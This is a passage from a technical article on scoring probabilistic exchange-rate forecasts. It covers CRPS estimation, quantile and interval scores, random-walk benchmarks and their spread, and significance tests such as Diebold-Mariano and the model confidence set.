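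Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived how large the bias is. They were studying weather ensembles, which are sets of simulations of the same future weather. On average, the plug-in score is too high by $E|X - X'|/(2m)$, where $X$ and $X'$ are two different draws. If the forecast is calibrated and the draws are independent, the outcome behaves like one more draw, so its average distance from a draw is also $E|X - X'|$. The true expected score is then

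$$E|X - X'| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'| = \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

and the excess is exactly $1/m$ of it. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the true expected score is 1.410 percentage points.

| Number of draws | Expected plug-in score | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.552 | 10% |
| 50 | 1.439 | 2% |
| 100 | 1.425 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 1.411 | 0.025% |

The rule also holds roughly for forecasts that are not perfectly calibrated. Leutbecher reports in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that it describes the European weather centre's ensembles reasonably well for up to 200 members. Compared with 50 members, using 100 improves the CRPS by 1% and using 20 worsens it by 3%.

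With 4,000 draws the bias is negligible, but it matters when a researcher simulates only 50 draws from a slow model and scores the random walk with the exact normal formula. The bias then makes the model's score 2% worse, which could hide a real improvement. Simulating both forecasts with 50 draws doesn't solve this, because the bias grows with the spread of the forecast. It is 0.028 for a standard deviation of 2.5% and 0.017 for one of 1.5%, so the plug-in formula favours the narrower forecast.

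The correction works only if the draws are independent. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, analysed adjustments that link the members of a weather ensemble through their shared average. When he tuned such an adjustment to minimise the corrected score, the resulting forecasts were too wide. The corrected score can also mislead for currencies. Suppose a forecaster makes 50 draws from the correct normal distribution, then shifts them so that they average exactly 0%, to match the random walk. Their corrected score averages about 1.40, which is 1% below the expected score of the correct distribution, the best that any forecast should be able to achieve.

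Neighbouring MCMC draws also tend to resemble each other, so $m$ of them contain less information than $m$ independent ones. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016) show in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* that the plug-in score still converges to the right value as the number of draws grows, provided the forecast has a finite mean and the chain has reached its stationary distribution. A popular shortcut is to put the mean and standard deviation of the draws into the normal formula, but this does not converge to the right value unless the forecast is normal. Stochastic volatility makes very large moves more likely than they would be under a normal distribution, so more draws would not remove the shortcut's error.

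Krüger and colleagues favour another method where the model permits it. It averages the normal curves implied by the sets of parameters, instead of simulating one exchange-rate change from each set. When they tested it on a forecast whose true distribution they knew, the average over 150 sets of parameters typically came closer to that distribution, as measured by the CRPS, than a smoothed curve through 20,000 simulated values.

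Comparing every pair among 4,000 draws takes 16 million distances for each forecast, and a study may have hundreds of forecasts for each of a dozen models. Sorting the draws from smallest, $X_{(1)}$, to largest, $X_{(m)}$, gives the plug-in score much faster:

$$\text{CRPS}_{\text{plug-in}} = \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(X_{(i)} - y)\left(m\,\mathbf{1}\{y < X_{(i)}\} - i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

For the four draws above, the sum is 2.5 + 6 + 5 + 3.5 = 17, and 17 × 2/16 = 2.125, as before.

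### Scoring a set of quantiles

Some forecasters provide only quantiles. Since the CRPS is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels, a dense grid of equally spaced quantiles gives a good approximation:

$$\text{CRPS} \approx \frac{2}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} L_{\tau_k}(q_{\tau_k}, y).$$

The approximation converges to the exact score as the grid fills the range from 0 to 1, as *CRPS Learning* (2021) explains.

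Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, point out that some electricity-price studies average the pinball loss over 99 percentiles and call the result the CRPS, although it is half the CRPS because the factor of 2 is missing. A plain average is correct when the quantile loss already includes the 2, as in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020). Omitting the 2 from every score leaves rankings and percentage gains unchanged, but the scores can't be compared directly with those from studies that include it.

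Readers can often tell whether a study has halved the CRPS by comparing it with the study's other error measures. For a calibrated normal forecast, the full CRPS is 0.71 times the MAE and 0.56 times the RMSE. In Lipiecki and Weron's results for Germany, the CRPS is between 0.73 and 0.77 times the MAE for every model, so they did not halve it. Fan and colleagues report a CRPS of 0.5226 and an RMSE of 0.9546 for the random walk one month ahead, a ratio of 0.55, so they also report the full score.

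With only a few quantiles, the weights on their losses matter. Suppose a bank publishes the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles of the normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2.5%. If the forecast is calibrated, doubling the plain average of the five losses gives an expected score of 1.24, 12% below the true 1.41, because the two outer quantiles have small losses but count as much as the others. *Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) instead weights each loss by the range of levels that its quantile represents. Weights of 0.15, 0.225, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.15 follow this principle and give 1.37, which is 3% too low.

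Forecasters who publish intervals often use the weighted interval score. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1 - \alpha$, the interval score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u, 0).$$

It charges for the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The weighted version combines $K$ intervals with the median forecast $m$:

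$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), a study of automated forecasting systems, uses the weighted interval score with the median and the central 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. For the EUR/USD forecast, an outcome of +3% lies inside the 80% and 90% intervals but above the 50% interval, which ends at 1.69%. The score is 1.35, of which 0.54 comes from the widths of the intervals and 0.80 from the outcome being above the median and the 50% interval. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) also describes this split, which is a practical advantage of the score.

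The weighted interval score converges to the CRPS as the number of intervals grows, but with three intervals the gap is large. The exact CRPS in the example is 1.87. If the forecast is calibrated, its seven-quantile score would average 1.14 over many months, compared with 1.41 for the exact CRPS. Two models can be compared by the same weighted interval score, but comparing one model's weighted interval score with another's exact CRPS would give the first an advantage of about 19%.

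### Units and the choice of target

A CRPS in yen per dollar depends on the level of the exchange rate. A miss of 1% was about 0.8 yen when the dollar bought 76 yen in 2011, and 1.6 yen when it bought 160 in 2024. In an average over both periods, the same percentage miss would therefore count about twice as much in the later one. *Financial density forecasts* (2018) scores returns instead of prices for this reason, since the Spanish stock index futures it studies ranged from 1,882 to 15,945.5 points. Its formula also takes the square root of each date's score before averaging, which gives large misses less weight. The score is then no longer proper, because forecasters can improve their expected result by stating too narrow a spread.

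Using log changes avoids the problem of scoring exchange-rate levels. Scoring the future log rate gives the same CRPS as scoring the log change from today, because subtracting today's known log rate shifts the forecast and the outcome equally.

Some studies also standardise their data. Fan and colleagues rescale every variable to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their CRPS of 0.5226 is in standard deviations. If the pound's monthly changes have a standard deviation of 2.5%, that score equals 1.31 percentage points. Dividing all changes by one constant does not affect which model scores best, but subtracting a mean can, because a forecast of zero on standardised data is a forecast of the average change, which may not be zero. If the average comes from the whole sample, it also contains information from after the forecast date.

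At horizons beyond one month, "the change" can mean the cumulative change from today to month $t + h$, as in Meese and Rogoff's tests, or the change during month $t + h$ alone. Fan and colleagues forecast the single month, so their random walk's CRPS is nearly the same at twelve months (0.5267) as at one (0.5226). For cumulative changes under a random walk whose monthly steps have a standard deviation of 2.5%, the twelve-month standard deviation is 8.7%, and the expected CRPS rises from 1.41 at one month to 4.89 at twelve. Someone who owes euros in a year cares about the cumulative change, which a model may forecast poorly even if it scores well for the single month.

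A model that forecasts each month can also produce the distribution of the cumulative change, but only by adding up the months within each simulated path before scoring, as the "sum CRPS" in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) does. Adding up the monthly quantiles gives the wrong answer. In the running example, the 90% quantile of one month's change is 3.2%, and twelve of them add up to 38%, but the 90% quantile of the twelve-month change is only 11% because rises and falls partly cancel.

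Cumulative forecasts also overlap. Twelve-month forecasts from January and February share eleven months of exchange-rate moves, so one large move affects twelve scores in a row. The 200 months in the pound sample contain only 16 separate twelve-month periods. The average is still a valid estimate, but it is much less precise than an average of 189 or 200 independent scores would be. The overlap also causes runs of misses, even when the forecasts are good. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, allow for dependence between misses up to $h - 1$ periods apart when they check their interval forecasts. Tests that compare average scores need a similar allowance.

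### Data that forecasters had at the time

Past exchange rates stay the same, but statistical offices revise data on output, the money supply and prices, sometimes for years. They also publish the first figure for a month only some weeks after it ends. Economists call a forecasting exercise pseudo-out-of-sample when they simulate past forecasts with a later version of the data, as Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues do for US data from 1980 to 2013. The random walk uses no economic data, so any advantage from using revised figures, or figures not yet published at the forecast date, goes to the economic model.

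Fan and colleagues estimate potential output for each month with a filter that uses only earlier data. But their Taylor-rule model makes its forecast at the end of month $t$ with that month's inflation and output, which nobody would have known yet. Lagging inflation and output by a month or two would solve this, and using archived figures as first published would deal with revisions. Fan and colleagues also report forecasts that use future values of the predictors, as Meese and Rogoff did, but they keep these in an appendix and call them pseudo predictions.

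### Averaging across currencies

A study of several currencies can average the scores over currencies as well as months. *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data* (2020) similarly averages the CRPS over all the units in a panel. This works well if the units are about equally volatile, but currencies differ in volatility.

Suppose one currency's monthly changes have a standard deviation of 3%, while those of another, tightly managed by its central bank, have a standard deviation of 0.5%. The expected scores of a correct forecast are 1.69 and 0.28, which average 0.99. Suppose a new model then improves the first score by 5% and worsens the second by 20%. The average falls to 0.97, an apparent improvement of 1.4%. If the researcher instead divides each currency's new score by its old one and averages the two ratios, the average is 1.075, a deterioration of 7.5%. Both figures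 are correct, but the first mostly reflects the volatile currency because its scores are larger.

Another approach, used in *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster*, is to sum the quantile losses of all series at each horizon and divide by the sum of the absolute outcomes. When the outcomes are exchange-rate changes, the divisor is the total absolute error of the no-change forecast. The result has no unit, but volatile currencies still dominate it because the losses are summed before the division. *Evolving with Open Worlds*, whose questions have many different units, ranks the systems within each question and never averages raw scores across questions. For currencies, the safest presentation is a table with one row per currency and any pooled figure below.

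### Looking behind the average

A model's whole advantage in average score can come from a few months. A plot of the cumulative score difference shows when this has happened. The table uses the five months of invented data from the comparison of MAE and RMSE, and two normal forecasts centred on 0%, with standard deviations of 2.5% and 1.5%.

| Month | Actual change | CRPS, σ = 2.5% | CRPS, σ = 1.5% | Cumulative advantage of σ = 2.5% |
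|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.74 | 0.61 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.19 | 1.28 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.74 | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +5 | 3.63 | 4.15 | +0.34 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.74 | 0.61 | +0.21 |

The wider forecast has the better average, 1.41 against 1.45, but it scored worse in three of the five months and had the worse running total until the large move in month 4. In a plot of the last column, a steady rise would mean that the wider forecast was better most of the time, while a single jump, as here, means that the result depends on one event. Volatile months often influence the average in this way. The advantage can still be real, because a density forecast should allow for large moves, but five months with one such move are weak evidence that the wider spread is right.

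Averages over parts of the sample give the same information in numbers. In months 1 to 3 the narrower forecast has the better average score, 0.83 against 0.89, and in months 4 and 5 the wider one does, 2.19 against 2.38. Researchers should choose the dividing dates before seeing the scores, because a search for the best split will nearly always find a period in which a favoured model scores better. For the pound, obvious dividing dates are the 2008 financial crisis and June 2016, the month of the vote to leave the European Union, when the currency fell by about 8% against the dollar.

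## Comparing a model with the random walk

A CRPS means little without a benchmark, so researchers compare a model's average CRPS with the random walk's over the same months. A badly chosen spread for the random walk can make a model that cannot predict exchange rates look much better than it is.

### Difference, ratio and skill score

Suppose the random walk's average CRPS over 200 months is 1.40 percentage points and a model's is 1.33. Researchers can report this result in three ways.

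| Form | Calculation | Result | The model did better if the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1.33 − 1.40 | −0.07 | below 0 |
| Ratio, or relative CRPS | 1.33 / 1.40 | 0.95 | below 1 |
| Skill score | 1 − 1.33 / 1.40 | 0.05, or 5% | above 0 |

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and there is no lower limit. Subtracting a ratio from 1 gives the skill score, but a difference is hard to interpret without the random walk's score. Fan and colleagues report CRPS as differences and RMSE as ratios. One of their models predicts exchange-rate changes from the gap between two countries' interest rates, with coefficients that can change over time or become zero. One month ahead, its CRPS is 0.0095 lower than the random walk's 0.5226, which gives a ratio of 0.982 and a skill score of 1.8%. Its RMSE ratio is 0.984, so the model's gain is nearly the same on both measures, which is not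 obvious from the published figures.

The best method in *Financial density forecasts* has a CRPS of −0.286% compared with its benchmark. Because the study scores returns, this figure appears to be a difference in percentage points of return, not a relative improvement of 0.286%.

Studies should also average the scores before dividing them, because averaging monthly ratios can reverse the ranking. In the five invented months used earlier, the normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2.5% had an average CRPS of 1.41, against 1.45 for the one with 1.5%. The ratio of these averages is 0.97, so the wider forecast was 3% better. The average of the five monthly ratios is 1.09, which makes the wider forecast look 9% worse. This average gives the most weight to quiet months, when the benchmark's score is low. It is also not a proper score, because a forecaster can get a better expected result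 by stating too narrow a spread.

RMSE tables can have a similar problem. Some studies call RMSE the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE). If a table labelled RMSFE actually reports ratios of mean squared errors, an entry of 0.94 corresponds to an RMSE ratio of 0.97, which is a smaller improvement. The square root is the right figure to compare with a relative CRPS, because RMSE and the CRPS are both in the units of the exchange-rate change.

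"Theil's U" is also ambiguous. It often means a model's RMSE divided by the random walk's, which would be 0.0197/0.0158 = 1.25 for the linear regression of Agyekum and colleagues. Their formula instead divides the model's RMSE by the typical level of the exchange rate, about 1.40 Canadian dollars. That gives roughly 0.014 for the regression and 0.011 for the random walk, so a value far below 1 under this formula does not show that a model beat the random walk.

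### Choosing the random walk's spread

The random walk is easiest to beat when it is treated as a point forecast, with no spread. If changes are normal with standard deviation σ, its expected CRPS is then 0.798σ, against 0.564σ for a normal forecast with the same centre and the correct spread. The skill score is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or 29%, for any currency and any volatility. A forecaster can achieve this gain by estimating how much the currency usually moves, without being able to predict its direction.

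A random walk with a spread can still be a weak benchmark. If its standard deviation is twice the correct one, for example, its expected score is 16% too high. Four methods of choosing the spread are common:

- A constant spread uses the standard deviation of all past changes.
- A rolling spread uses only the most recent changes, such as the last twelve months.
- A GARCH model sets next month's variance to a weighted sum of a constant, the latest squared change and this month's variance.
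- A stochastic-volatility model lets the logarithm of the variance drift back towards an average, with random shocks of its own.

The next table shows how the first three react to an invented history. The currency moves up or down by 2.5% every month for ten years, then by 5% in one month, then by 1% in each of the next twelve. The GARCH variance is 0.625 plus 0.1 times the latest squared change plus 0.8 times the previous variance.

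| Method | Standard deviation forecast after the 5% month | After twelve more months of 1% changes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.53% | 2.43% |
| Rolling, twelve months | 2.80% | 1.00% |
| GARCH | 2.85% | 1.98% |

After a large exchange-rate change, the constant spread hardly moves. The rolling spread is a noisy estimate because it uses only twelve observations, and the large change stops affecting it after leaving the window. The GARCH spread rises quickly and then declines smoothly. A stochastic-volatility model behaves similarly on average but gives more probability to very large moves.

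Evidence from currencies and stocks suggests that the choice of spread for the random walk affects the comparison. Abbate and Marcellino found that constant-parameter models gave intervals that were too wide. Their largest improvements came from letting volatility change over time, rather than the economic relationships. A random walk could also have changing volatility, without any economic data. In *Financial density forecasts*, which covers stock index futures, the benchmark's spread came from six months of data. Five-year windows gave lower errors with every method based on past returns, and two GARCH-type models did best among those methods. A model may therefore beat a six-month benchmark only because six months is too short.

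Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, combined 32 models in two ways to forecast nine currencies against the dollar, using monthly data from 1990 to 2020. The two combinations forecast the mean equally well, but one gave wider 90% intervals for every currency, which contained up to 96% of outcomes. Wu and Griffin then adjusted the forecast probabilities using past errors in those probabilities. For the yen, this improved the wider combination's interval score by about 7%. The other combination gained little because it was already close to calibrated for most currencies. A competing model could similarly score better than a benchmark with overly wide intervals without forecasting the mean any better.

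Fan and colleagues use a random walk with stochastic volatility, which should be a demanding benchmark, but its one-month distributions were too wide. Only 16 of the 200 outcomes fell in their top and bottom tenths, where 40 were expected. The models with flexible coefficients came much closer, with about 37. Their RMSEs were 0.9% to 1.6% lower than the random walk's and their CRPSs were 1.0% to 1.8% lower, so their better centres probably account for much of the CRPS gain. Adding a constant drift to the random walk changed its CRPS by less than 0.5% at the four horizons that Fan and colleagues tabulate.

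Small details of the simulation can also change the spread. The simulated random walk in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* ignores weekends, when rates do not move. If a simulation takes a daily variance from trading days and applies it to all seven days of the week, the standard deviation is too large by a factor of √(7/5), or about 18%.

Studies do not always make the benchmark's spread clear. In *Exchange rate predictive densities and currency risks*, Yapi (2020) forecast eight currencies against the dollar from interest-rate differences, re-estimating the model on rolling five-year windows. The model's log scores were significantly better than the random walk's one month ahead and significantly worse at three, six and twelve months. In describing the test, Yapi calls the benchmark "the well-known random walk" and does not specify a spread. The better one-month scores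 could therefore come from interest rates, the flexible shape of the model's distributions, or a poor spread in the benchmark.

*Model instability in predictive exchange rate regressions* (2018) uses models that switch between regimes with different coefficients. Their density forecasts improved most on the random walk when volatility was high. The models may have captured economic relationships that hold only in turbulent times, but the same pattern would appear if the random walk's forecast distribution were slow to widen as volatility rose.

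A good way to separate these explanations is to give the random walk the same volatility model as its competitor, so that the two differ only in the economic variables. If the competitor's advantage disappears, it came from the volatility model.

### Hourly forecasts without a density benchmark

Kodeih and colleagues' study of the US–Canadian dollar rate shows how much a missing benchmark can matter. They examined which parts of central-bank news help forecast the rate, using 17,517 hourly rates and 927 news articles from June 2024 to June 2026. A language model labelled each article as implying tighter, looser, neutral or mixed monetary policy. The researchers used these labels and the articles' timing to build predictors for three machine-learning methods based on decision trees, and forecast the rate 1, 3, 8 and 24 hours ahead.

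For point forecasts they do report a random walk. The shares of variation quoted earlier for one hour ahead, 0.915 for the best model and 0.9988 for the random walk, are R² values. R² is a skill score based on squared error, but its benchmark is the average exchange rate over the test period, which is a very poor forecast of the rate an hour from now. With the random walk as the benchmark, the model's skill score is 1 − (1 − 0.9150)/(1 − 0.9988), or about −70. At 24 hours the R² values are 0.844 and 0.976, which gives a skill score of −5.6.

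For density forecasts they report the pinball loss, the weighted interval score and the coverage of 90% intervals, but they give none of these for a random walk. They compare the full set of predictors with a reduced set, made by removing seven features one by one. The reduced set scored better at every horizon, by 56% at one hour and 11% at 24 hours. The pinball loss is 1.39 times the interval score in every case, so the two scores contain the same information and do not confirm each other. Since one US dollar cost about 1.39 Canadian dollars in this period, the pinball loss is probably in Canadian dollars and the interval score is probably a fraction of the rate.

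The last column of the table gives an estimate of the missing benchmark based on the point forecasts. It is the random walk's RMSE, as a fraction of the rate, multiplied by 0.564, the ratio of CRPS to RMSE for a calibrated normal forecast.

| Horizon | Interval score, all predictors | Interval score, reduced set | Estimated score of a normal random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0024 | 0.0011 | 0.0004 |
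| 3 hours | 0.0027 | 0.0014 | 0.0006 |
| 8 hours | 0.0029 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 24 hours | 0.0033 | 0.0029 | 0.0016 |

The estimate is rough and uses a standard deviation that nobody knew in advance. Still, the random walk's score is little more than half the reduced model's at 24 hours and about a third of it at one hour. If the interval scores are in Canadian dollars, the gap is smaller, but the random walk remains ahead at every horizon. The reduced set improves on the original model, which was far behind the random walk.

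Calibration got worse at three of the four horizons. At 24 hours, the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals fell from 57.9% to 46.3%, while the score improved. This can happen because coverage depends only on how often the intervals miss, while the interval score also depends on their width and the size of the misses. Neither set of intervals was usable as published, because about half of the outcomes fell outside them, instead of one in ten. Kodeih and colleagues evaluated a method for correcting the intervals separately.

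The study's models also forecast the direction of the exchange rate, with a reported accuracy of 66.1% at one hour, against 63.1% for always choosing the more common direction. Weekends could explain this result. Repeated weekend prices fill about 48 of the 168 hours in a week, and the study counts "no change" as "not up". A forecaster who says "up" whenever the market is open and "not up" whenever it is closed would be right about 65% of the time without using any news. The balanced accuracy of this rule (the average of the success rates for "up" and "not up") would be about 0.73, compared with the models' 0.72.

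### Testing a difference in scores

A model with a lower average CRPS than the random walk may only have been lucky. To test this, researchers calculate the score difference for each month,

$$d_t = \text{CRPS}_{t}^{\text{random walk}} - \text{CRPS}_{t}^{\text{model}},$$

and check whether its average $\bar{d}$ is too far from zero to be a coincidence. The usual test is the Diebold–Mariano test, which works with the CRPS, squared errors or any other score. Its statistic is

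$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{\Omega}/n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of forecasts and $\hat{\Omega}$ estimates the variance of $d_t$, with an allowance for dependence between months. In a large sample with no true difference, $DM$ is approximately standard normal, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level.

In the five-month example, the monthly advantages of the wider forecast were −0.13, +0.09, −0.13, +0.52 and −0.13. Their average is 0.042 and their standard deviation is 0.26, so the statistic is 0.042/(0.26/√5), or about 0.4. Chance alone could easily produce a lead of this size.

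Detecting even a sizeable difference between forecasts requires a large sample. Suppose the true standard deviation of monthly changes is 2.5% and a researcher compares the correct normal forecast with one that has a standard deviation of 1.5%. The correct forecast has a skill score of 4.7% relative to the narrower one. The monthly score difference has an expected value of 0.07 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The researcher needs about 105 months, or nearly nine years, for an 80% chance of a significant result. The one-month CRPS gains of Fan and colleagues' flexible models are below 2%, so it is unsurprising that they found few significant differences when they tested each model's squared errors against the random walk's.

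The allowance for dependence usually follows Newey and West:

$$\hat{\Omega} = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{k}{L+1}\right)\hat{\gamma}_k.$$

Here $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of $d_t$ and $\hat{\gamma}_k$ is its covariance with the value $k$ months earlier. The researcher must choose the number of lags $L$. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) uses the cube root of the number of forecasts, rounded down, while Wu and Griffin use $4(n/100)^{2/9}$. For 200 months these rules give 5 and 4 lags. Neither is enough for overlapping twelve-month forecasts, whose dependence extends to 11 lags. Ignoring the overlap altogether can shrink the standard error to about a third of its correct size.

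Significance depends on how steady a difference is as well as on its size. The test statistic of Agyekum and colleagues probably has the wrong sign. If so, linear regression was significantly worse than the random walk (p = 0.007), while a random forest with a slightly higher RMSE than the regression was not. The regression's difference from the random walk must therefore have been steadier. But with only 18 months of data, $\hat{\Omega}$ is unreliable.

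### Models that contain the random walk

Most economic models become a random walk if their coefficients are zero, so the random walk is said to be nested in the model. If exchange rates really are unpredictable, noise in the model's estimated coefficients gives it a worse expected score than the random walk. In that case, the two forecasts also become almost the same as the estimation sample grows, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic stops being approximately normal.

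For squared error, the Clark–West test corrects for the noise. If the random walk forecasts 0 and the model forecasts $\hat{y}$, the random walk's squared error minus the model's is

$$y^2 - (y - \hat{y})^2 = 2y\hat{y} - \hat{y}^2.$$

The random walk's squared error minus the model's is $2y\hat{y} - \hat{y}^2$, where $y$ is the actual change and $\hat{y}$ is the model's forecast of it. When the change is unpredictable, $2y\hat{y}$ averages zero, and $-\hat{y}^2$ is the accuracy the model loses to noise in its forecasts. Clark and West add $\hat{y}^2$ back and test whether the average of $2y\hat{y}$ is above zero. A significant result is evidence that the model contains some information, but not that its forecasts are better than the random walk's. The CRPS does not separate into two such terms, so the same correction does not apply to it.

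The Giacomini–White test treats estimation noise as part of the forecasting method. Its null hypothesis is that the two methods, including their data windows and estimation procedures, have the same expected score, which suits someone choosing which forecasts to use. The test requires an estimation window of limited length, such as a rolling one, so that the noise never disappears. This rules out an expanding window. A conditional version checks whether anything known at the forecast date, such as current volatility, predicts which method will do better. Wu and Griffin use the simpler unconditional version. Their adjustments did not significantly improve the log score of the nearly calibrated combination for any of the nine currencies, and all the significant changes were losses.

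### Many models and many currencies

When a study tests many models, some will beat the random walk by luck. Hansen and colleagues' model confidence set addresses this by comparing all the models at once. The procedure tests whether every model has the same expected score. If the test rejects equality, the researcher removes the worst model and repeats the test until it no longer rejects. At the 95% level, the final set contains the best model with about 95% probability. *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025) applies the procedure to both CRPS and log scores.

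Fan and colleagues compared 37 models by CRPS, and the one-month confidence set kept 32 of them. Their seven flexible models took the first seven places. The random walk came fourteenth but stayed in the set, so the evidence favours the flexible models without ruling it out. The set excluded three versions of a linear monetary model whose CRPS was only about 1% worse than the random walk's, but kept one model that was 7.6% worse. This can happen because, as with the Diebold–Mariano test, a small but regular loss can be stronger evidence against a model than a large, erratic one.

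Fan and colleagues combined 84 Diebold–Mariano statistics for squared error, from seven models at twelve horizons, in a joint Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gave a p-value of 0.0000. The test assumes that the statistics are independent, but all 84 come from the same 200 months of one exchange rate and share the same benchmark. If the random walk had a few unusually bad months, most of the statistics would rise together. The p-value therefore greatly overstates the evidence.

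Testing several currencies also raises the chance of a false positive. If no model has any skill and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 37% for nine currencies and 84% for nine currencies at four horizons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With nine currencies, a p-value must be below 0.0056 to count as significant.

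The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Kodeih and colleagues use to test their predictors, is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/9, and so on, then counts every result up to the last one that passes as significant. If the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.010 and 0.015 and the rest are above 0.05, the results are significant for three currencies under this procedure and for one under the Bonferroni correction.

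Exchange rates against the dollar are not independent, because a general rise in the dollar moves all of them. To test the whole group at once, a researcher can divide each currency's score differences by its benchmark's average score, average the results across currencies within each month, and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting monthly series. Dependence between currencies in the same month affects the variance of that series, so the test accounts for it.

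## Why CRPS and RMSE can rank models differently

Even when a significance test shows that one model's lead over another is probably real, the CRPS and RMSE may rank the two models differently. This is because a model gets the best expected RMSE by forecasting the mean of the true distribution, and the best expected MAE by forecasting its median, but it gets the best expected CRPS by forecasting the whole distribution correctly.

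### Three measures with different best forecasts

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and showed that the choice of error measure can change which forecaster ranks first. Each value is the square of a normal variable whose variance changes daily, so most values are small and a few are very large. The "statistician" knows each day's variance and forecasts the true mean, while the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97.

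The pessimist wins because the distribution is skewed. Its median is 0.455 times its mean, so the true mean is too high a forecast on most days. A forecaster who knew beforehand that MAE would be the criterion could report the median and get an MAE of 0.86.

The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so the CRPS would also put the pessimist slightly ahead if both forecasters gave single numbers. If the statistician instead reported the full distribution, its expected CRPS would be about 0.64, far below both. (Half the average distance between two draws is 2/π times the day's variance, and the variance averages 1.)

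To produce an error table, researchers usually take the mean of the simulated draws as the point forecast and calculate both RMSE and MAE from it. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* calls it incoherent to grade a reported mean by absolute error, because a forecaster who had known that absolute error would be the measure would have reported the median.

The remedy in that 2023 paper, which follows Gneiting, is to tell forecasters in advance either which measure will be used to evaluate their forecasts or which feature of the distribution to report.

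### The cost of a wrong centre and a wrong spread

Exchange-rate changes are much less skewed than squared changes, and a normal distribution has the same mean and median. To see why the CRPS and RMSE can still rank models differently, suppose the true monthly change is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation $s$. A model forecasts a normal distribution with mean μ + δ and standard deviation $s(1 + \varepsilon)$, so δ is the error in the forecast mean and ε is the relative error in the forecast standard deviation.

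The expected CRPS is the average distance between a draw $X$ from the forecast and the outcome $Y$, less half the average distance between two draws. The difference $X - Y$ is normal with mean δ and variance $s^2 + s^2(1+\varepsilon)^2$, and the average size of a normal variable has an exact formula. With $b = \delta/s$ and $r = 1 + \varepsilon$, the result is

$$E[\text{CRPS}] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left[\sqrt{2 + 2r^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2 + 2r^2}\right) + \sqrt{\pi}\,b\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2 + 2r^2}}\right) - r\right],$$

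where $\operatorname{erf}(x) = 2\Phi(x\sqrt{2}) - 1$. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, reached the same formula by integrating the CRPS of a normal forecast over normal outcomes.

For a correct forecast, $b = 0$ and $r = 1$, so the bracket equals 2 − 1 = 1. Small errors change it as follows:

- **Centre.** With $r = 1$, the first term is about $2 - b^2/2$ and the second about $b^2$. The bracket rises to $1 + b^2/2$.
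- **Spread.** With $b = 0$, the square root is $\sqrt{4 + 4\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2}$, or about $2 + \varepsilon + \varepsilon^2/4$. Subtracting $r = 1 + \varepsilon$ leaves $1 + \varepsilon^2/4$.

The RMSE of the model's centre is $\sqrt{s^2 + \delta^2}$, so for small errors

$$E[\text{CRPS}] \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{2s^2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\right), \qquad \text{RMSE} \approx s\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

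An error in the centre raises both measures by the same percentage. For example, if the centre is off by a fifth of a standard deviation, both rise by 2%. An error in the spread raises only the CRPS, and the next table shows by exactly how much when the centre is right.

| Stated spread, as a multiple of the correct one | Increase in CRPS | Approximation ε²/4 | Increase in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
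| 0 (a point forecast) | 41% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 16.2% | 25% | 0 |

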